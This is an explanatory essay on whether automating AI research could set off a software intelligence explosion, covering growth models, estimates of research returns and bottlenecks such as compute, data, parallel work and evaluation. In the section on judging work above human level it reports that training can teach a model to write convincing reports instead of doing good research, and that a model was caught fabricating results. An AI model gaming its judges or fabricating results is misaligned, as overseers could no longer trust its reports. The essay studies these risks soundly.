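At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. The company said that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" in a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects recursive self-improvement at the current pace of progress, with future systems that increasingly "drive their own development", according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

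At Anthropic, people are still better at what researchers call taste, which gentic.news describes as choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach is a dead end. Taste is hard to automate partly because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Claude's growing success at choosing the next step suggests that people's advantage is shrinking for decisions whose results arrive quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing a research programme.

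So far, the companies have handed over much of the work and some of the small decisions, but few of the large ones. Anthropic thinks this division could continue for some time. According to The Decoder, the company considers three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes research ever more efficient while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems take over building their successors entirely. Anthropic sees itself heading for the second, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

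Keeping control of the direction would be very different from supervising a team today. If 100 people did the work of 10,000, each would be responsible for as much output as 100 people produce now. In an eight-hour day, each would have less than five minutes to check what is now a full day's work by one person. If they did the work of 100,000, each would have about 29 seconds. People in such a company could still choose its goals and approve its largest training runs, but they would have to rely on AI systems' reports of what had happened in between.

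## The argument that AI building AI would accelerate progress

AI systems could take over most of the work on their successors without making progress any faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, even a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers might only keep progress at its present pace. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that the workforce would grow fast enough to more than make up for this. The argument has four premises:

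1. AI systems can do AI R&D as well as the people who do it now.
2. When they do, the effective research workforce becomes much larger.
3. The larger workforce makes better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.
4. These gains outrun the rising difficulty of research.

The first premise does not yet hold in full, so the rest of the argument concerns what would happen once it did.

Its fullest recent statement is the September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. The 22 authors include people at companies that are trying to automate the research, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered today's neural networks. Two other authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already taken up the question in 2025, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*

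A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on this version because software improvements take effect quickly. A better chip may need years of manufacturing and construction before it speeds anything up, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately.

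Technologies have helped to improve themselves before without causing explosive progress. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because AI systems could replace people in a growing share of research tasks. Each software improvement would then speed up a larger part of the research than the last.

### How large the workforce could be

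Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text that a company's models could produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so half a million tokens can stand in for one researcher's working day. Then

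10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues let the number of tokens per working day vary tenfold in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, but it could easily need more, because harder problems may take longer reasoning. OpenAI would also have to take all of this computing power away from its customers. Even if expert work took 100 times as many tokens and OpenAI could spare only a tenth of the computing power, it would still have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. A more serious problem is that copies of one model share the same mistakes, so 20 million copies may be worth far fewer than 20 million different people.

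The AI workforce would also grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. The AI workforce would grow more slowly from software improvements alone, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware.

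To show why the amount of research labour matters, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow a lot. The argument is reasonable, but a tenfold increase might not speed up progress as much as a tenfold cut would slow it. A company that lost nine in ten of its researchers would have to abandon good projects, while one with ten times as many might spend most of the extra labour on ideas it had previously rejected.

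### The growth model

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. To find out whether a growing AI workforce could overcome this, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If new software gets the same result from half the computation, A has doubled.
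- dA/dt is the speed at which A increases over time.
- E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how good they are.
- λ (lambda) describes the benefit of having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. A higher β means that they get harder faster.

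It is easier to see what the equation implies after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · E^λ

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of software quality halves each time quality doubles. When the researchers are human, companies can prevent this only if they keep hiring more of them.

After full automation, the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives

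growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. At exactly 1, the larger workforce offsets the harder problems, and software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a more intuitive definition of r, under which doubling the research input multiplies software quality by 2^r. If r is 2, doubling the workforce makes software four times as good, which is enough to run a workforce four times as large. If r is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes software only about 1.4 times as good, so each increase in the workforce is smaller than the last and the process dies out.

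A software improvement is exactly equivalent to a larger workforce only if it reduces the computing power needed to run a model. Other improvements make training more efficient, so the same chips produce a smarter model instead of more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth, but Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency. They acknowledge that this assumption is potentially questionable.

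### What the model predicts

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software improvements alone now double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For growth to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. Adding up the nine doublings gives

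4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, AI systems would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

The same arithmetic applies when r is below 1, a case Chan and colleagues do not work through. If β stays at 1.01 and λ falls to 0.81, r is about 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table compares this case with theirs and with one where r is exactly 1.

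| r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 17 months | about 11 times today's |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | same as today's |
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | 75 months | less than a third of today's |

Software improves about 500-fold in each row. This takes less than a year and a half when r is 1.39 and more than six years when r is 0.8.

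Even with r below 1, AI progress could speed up a great deal for a while. The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden growth in the workforce when automation arrives. Suppose that r is 0.8 and full automation makes the effective workforce ten times as large overnight. Software would at first improve about 6.5 times as fast as today, then gradually slow down, because acceleration doesn't sustain itself when r is below 1. By the time the pace had fallen back to today's level, software would be about 10,000 times as good. Reaching that point would take roughly two years, instead of five at today's pace.

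The 17-month estimate also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not only on their ratio, r. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the difference between them would be only about 0.2, and reaching ten times today's pace would take about 32 months. Smaller values are a real possibility, because Ho and Whitfill say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β well separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. They also consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress.

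If every doubling in the original example took 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Solomonoff's equations also produced infinite progress in a finite time, and Chan and colleagues take the infinity as a sign that the model breaks down. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and chips have a maximum speed. As AI approaches computational and physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

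### Estimating r from past research

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research on it had grown.

They measured improvement using existing estimates of the average yearly gain in each field. They measured research by counting published papers in a large database, selected by subject. For language models, for example, they counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

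All three central estimates of r are above 1. They range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Only the language model estimate has a 90% credible interval entirely above 1, from about 1.07 to 3.21. If the model is right, such an interval contains the true value with 90% probability. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

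The field closest to today's frontier models has the highest estimate, which is encouraging for the argument. But the intervals are wide, and they cover only the uncertainty within the model. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, not yearly data, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Models that reason at length before they answer may have increased it.

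Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. Many people who train models never publish, and a count of papers on language leaves out people in other fields whose ideas language models use. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its computing power from 2022 to 2025. In this method r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, with both in logarithms. They put the growth of software efficiency at about 1.1 a year, which means that it tripled. Compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so

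r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is just below the threshold, and it leaves out research outside OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, in which case including them would raise r. But they also note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the largest scales.

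A larger problem is that in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. Under Cobb-Douglas, a common economic formula for combining labour and equipment, extra researchers without extra compute would bring only about a third of the returns. Dividing by three puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1 and reduces even the 1.9 for language models to about 0.6. Whether this correction is right depends on how well AI researchers could make up for scarce compute, and there is little good evidence about that.

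Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software intelligence explosion is hard to rule out, but that statistics of this kind can't settle the question. They recommend experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

### Why r may be lower or higher

The strongest reason to suspect the estimates are too high is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels. If companies had not kept buying more chips, the same research might have achieved less. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

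However, most estimates cover only pre-training. They leave out post-training and better software for using tools, both of which have made models more capable. Counting these gains would raise the measured output of research, and therefore r.

The model may also understate the value of intelligence. It treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. As Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. If so, a smarter successor would add more to research than the model assumes, which would raise r. But if research output is measured by gains in intelligence rather than in software efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly, which would lower r.

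Existing estimates of r could also be too high or too low because they measure how efficiently developers train models, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently developers can run them. Nobody knows whether research improves both equally.

Economists developed the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel, so if the workforce became infinite, software would immediately become infinitely good. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, since even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality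 of software limits the contribution of extra researchers. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

These objections don't fully offset each other. The existing estimates make an r above 1 quite plausible when researchers and compute can grow together, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, the case a software intelligence explosion requires.

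### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The model so far assumes that AI systems do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do part of the research. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists.

Acceleration in AI progress is called self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to drive it while other inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay the same. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee this, because the research might get harder faster than the AI systems improve. Full automation may not be necessary either, if partial automation makes researchers productive enough.

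Software also affects its own improvement directly, since new ideas build on old ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone is too weak to keep growth steady. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson, among others, found the same for AI software. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

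The strength of this loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three of them is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, which equals r. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, research effort rises by 1% for every 1% rise in software quality, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

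Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on all three. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They use the relationship between compute and scores to set the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5. For the loop to be strong enough, the remaining factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

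There is no good direct measurement of this effect, but they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in 2026, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. That is well below the 15% threshold, which would have required AI to raise productivity more than ninefold.

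Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the benefit. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which over 16 points would be 2% to 4% a point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but it covers only pre-training. Other estimates they cite cover all of model development and range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the fourfold gain would clear. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally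 had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is an average, and the recent figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues think that each step in capability now helps research more than earlier steps did, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have brought a gain of about 19%. They therefore conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

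They also describe how to estimate the effect from companies' spending. Older data imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the same ability. But companies also spend R&D money on salaries and compute for experiments, so the gain in total research effort is proportionally smaller. For each point to increase total research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low.

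Running more AI researchers seems to help less than the estimate of 20 million might suggest. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but further spending brought smaller gains, which levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham's explanation is that agents quickly use up the easy improvements and cannot make the harder ones. This pattern comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. If other research is similar, running more of the same agents would add little, and companies would need more capable ones.

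Finally, an acceleration might be limited to the abilities that make AI systems good at AI R&D. AI systems could improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up model training and solving many problems in mathematics and programming, while remaining poor at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still broaden, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

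## What could slow or stop the loop

Besides researchers, research needs chips for experiments, training data, people to do what AI systems can't yet do, time, and a way to tell good results from bad ones. If any of these stays scarce, it could hold back progress no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. Such a bottleneck would be in addition to the diminishing returns that r measures. Whether it slows or stops the loop depends mostly on whether better AI systems also find ways around it.

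### Compute for experiments

A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than before, and might have fewer, because the AI researchers also need chips to run on. This matters less if extra thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might work out in advance that nine of her ten planned experiments are pointless, and so need only a tenth of the compute. But if every promising idea has to go through an expensive test, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go.

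Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard economic formula. Research effort F depends on research compute K and research labour L:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

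| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

When σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers can only double the effort.

If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires only that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. With a weight of two-thirds, that threshold is 3. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

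The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more companies responded by buying compute instead of hiring, the higher the estimate of σ. The result was 2.58, well above the threshold.

Their other model counts experiments instead of computing power. An experiment that shows how to train the next frontier model may have to be nearly as large as that model, so the same chips can run fewer experiments as models grow. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

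The estimates conflict because the two models imply different reasons why companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first model, compute was getting cheaper, so companies seem to have shifted spending towards it, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. In the second, experiments were getting more expensive relative to researchers, because frontier AI models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead.

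Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold for an explosion, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way.

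The best reply to the second model is that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were as informative as full-size ones, a company could run 1,000 of them with the same compute as one full-size experiment. But a fixed advantage does not change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, or find methods that need fewer of them. Chan and colleagues think both are possible, but warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they improve experiments and frontier training runs equally.

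Randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill recommend would test this, but they are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing but doubling both would help a lot, compute is the bottleneck.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Companies can pay experts to write more, but experts may struggle to demonstrate work beyond their own abilities.

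AI systems can generate training data, but a model trained only on another model's output may get worse. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions some rare fact, and a model learns from 1,000 texts picked at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, the model will lack the fact, and so will all later models trained only on its output. Over many generations, rare knowledge disappears and errors accumulate, which researchers call model collapse.

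Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human-written text in the training data and checking what the models produce. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, because a program can check which ones succeeded. Genewein and colleagues think that such data, from simulations and the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues mention evidence that most past progress in algorithms helped models get more out of the same data.

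AI research is well suited to learning by trial and error, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. In biology, an experiment may take weeks of laboratory work and still give an unclear answer. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to limit what a superintelligence would be good at than to stop AI systems from improving AI.

Outsiders know very little about what companies spend on data. If that spending rose quickly while models improved much more slowly in fields where their work can't be checked automatically, data would probably be the constraint in those fields.

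### Tasks that resist automation

If people still did a tenth of the research at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit research as a whole to ten times its old speed, however many AI researchers did the rest. A 100-fold speedup would require the human share to fall to 1% or less.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology, which lets the same chips do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology shrinks this share by μ% (mu). If μ is 0.5 and research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, each doubling of technology cuts the human share by about 30%, which makes research about 40% faster. With full automation, each doubling would make research twice as fast. Progress would therefore accelerate only if r were above 2, instead of above 1 as with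 full automation.

The economist Benjamin Jones likewise concludes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, its performance varies widely between tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely pass tests of complex debugging.

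This unevenness could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion and then stalls. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

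METR researchers compare agents that run out of easy improvements to robots that can pick apples only up to a certain height, as *Does AI speed up research?* explains. Adding more robots of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner but wouldn't reach the higher ones. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements worth about a week of professional effort.

However, a bottleneck in software research need not stop the loop, because software isn't the only thing that can improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that make one another more productive. It derives a condition under which the feedback between fields, together with the extra research that a growing economy can pay for, overcomes diminishing returns.

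Software and hardware progress could accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. To keep a constant percentage growth rate, each has to improve 1% faster for every 1% it has already improved. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a 1% improvement in either speeds up its own progress by only 0.7%. On its own, each would then see its growth rate gradually fall. But if a 1% improvement in either also speeds up the other by 0.4%, then a 1% improvement in both makes each improve 1.1% faster, and both growth rates rise.

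In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. The infinite growth is an artifact of the model, and the timing depends on its parameters. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as tasks were automated quickly enough. Bottlenecks therefore don't rule out an explosion in principle, but the simulation doesn't show that automation will be quick enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

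Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for greater chip production alone. These are rough judgments, and the loops with better odds are also slower because they require building factories. Part of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies, which can buy more chips as better models bring in more money. But investors still fund most of their spending, so this loop could weaken if investors lost confidence.

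Companies could detect this kind of bottleneck by recording the hours people spend on each task for every result used in a new model. If the total hours per result stopped falling while AI systems kept improving, the tasks still taking up those hours would be the bottleneck.

### Time and parallel research

If every new generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers thought. Each generation could still be a larger step than the last. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, or train a new one more efficiently to reach the same level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

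Research also takes time, even with unlimited staff. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories, machines and workers can make at least twice as many cars, because it can do everything twice. But if it doubles its research staff and both halves make the same discovery, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

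Some AI experiments have steps that depend on earlier steps, so more chips allow more of these experiments to run at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Coordination is also an obstacle, because researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and move to the most promising projects.

Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the usual growth model. It covers everything that helps researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of agents. The scarcer of research effort and parallelization technology then limits progress. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs but is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise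 the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Because AI systems are easy to copy and can share their records, Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Developers might also learn to make AI researchers more varied than human ones, though copies of a model currently think far too much alike. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of when this would happen, because they rely on growth rates from a time when researchers were usually scarcer than ways to organise them.

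Trammell also proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Without a fixed time, researchers could not tell whether agents were getting in one another's way or had used up the easy ideas. If groups stopped achieving more beyond a certain size, and better coordination software did not raise that size, the limit on parallel work would constrain progress.

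### Judging work above human level

Training can improve an AI system only if something scores its attempts, and a person or another model often scores research plans. Once the system's work surpasses the judge's ability, the judge's mistakes matter more.

Suppose AI researchers propose many changes to the next model. Half of them help, the other half do equal harm, and the company adopts those that its judge approves. If the judge is right with probability p, the average gain is 2p − 1 times what a perfect judge would achieve. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets 80% of the possible gain. At 55% this falls to 10%, and at 50% progress stops, however good the best proposals are.

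Training rewards whatever the judge rates highly, so an AI system trained to do research could learn to write convincing reports instead of doing good research. OpenAI has already caught a model fabricating results.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Somebody who could never have found a proof can use a program to verify it, and a company can measure whether a new algorithm trains models faster without understanding why it works. Such tests should keep the loop going for a while in the areas that have them. They are less helpful for choosing a research programme, whose value may take years to emerge. They also reveal little about a successor's goals, which are harder to test than its abilities. Companies could use AI systems as judges, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

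A company could test whether evaluation is becoming a bottleneck by showing its judges pairs of research proposals, recording which they prefer and later checking which ones worked. If the judges' accuracy fell towards 50% (chance) as the proposals became more advanced, their choices could no longer guide improvement.

A related obstacle is an abstraction barrier, a limit on the concepts that a system can form. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. A model trained only on their writings might have refined the theory faster than any chemist without ever discovering that burning consumes oxygen. Similarly, an AI system that learned mostly from human text might use existing ideas better than any person and still fail to find a new paradigm. It could keep making known methods more efficient, but the gains would eventually run out.

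The evidence for an abstraction barrier is weak. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying human games, although its designers gave it the rules. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results from 2026, including an AI-generated proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Both problems are hard, but people had already stated them using existing concepts. It would be stronger evidence against a barrier if researchers came to rely on concepts that an AI system had introduced. If AI systems produced more and more results for years and this still didn't happen, an abstraction barrier would be a plausible explanation.

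### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that its supporters have not shown why this would happen. Ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and physical limits eventually apply. More computing power has not brought proportional gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but nobody knows where AI research would level off.

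In the most relevant result of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which fits Thorstad's view. But years of progress could fit into months even if growth did not last very long. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality has to double between eight and nine times before progress becomes ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, equivalent to more than nine doublings. Improvement on that scale has happened before, at least by this measure, although the next nine doublings may be much harder.

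Another objection, from the computer scientist Peter Bentley, is that a cleverer program still needs hardware to run on and testing in the real world. This is convincing for robots, medicines and new chips, but less so for AI research, where most tests take place on computers. The hardware limit is also loosening, because each chip can do more. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen 13-fold a year on average since 2023, partly through better software. This answers only part of the objection, because developing new abilities still requires compute even when existing ones become cheaper to use.

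In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as earlier major technologies did. They expect the change to be slow enough for people to adapt, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. A survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues supports this view. Of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

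AI companies may adopt AI faster than other firms. They understand their own work, have detailed data on it and can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but the contrast with other firms is large. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that adoption will be slow across the economy, even if AI research accelerates inside a few companies.

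The most direct challenge comes from El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript still under review in November 2025. El Louadi claims that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that attempts brought modest gains for one or two cycles before levelling off. El Louadi also argues that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that even when systems seemed to improve themselves, people had chosen the goal and the range of possible changes.

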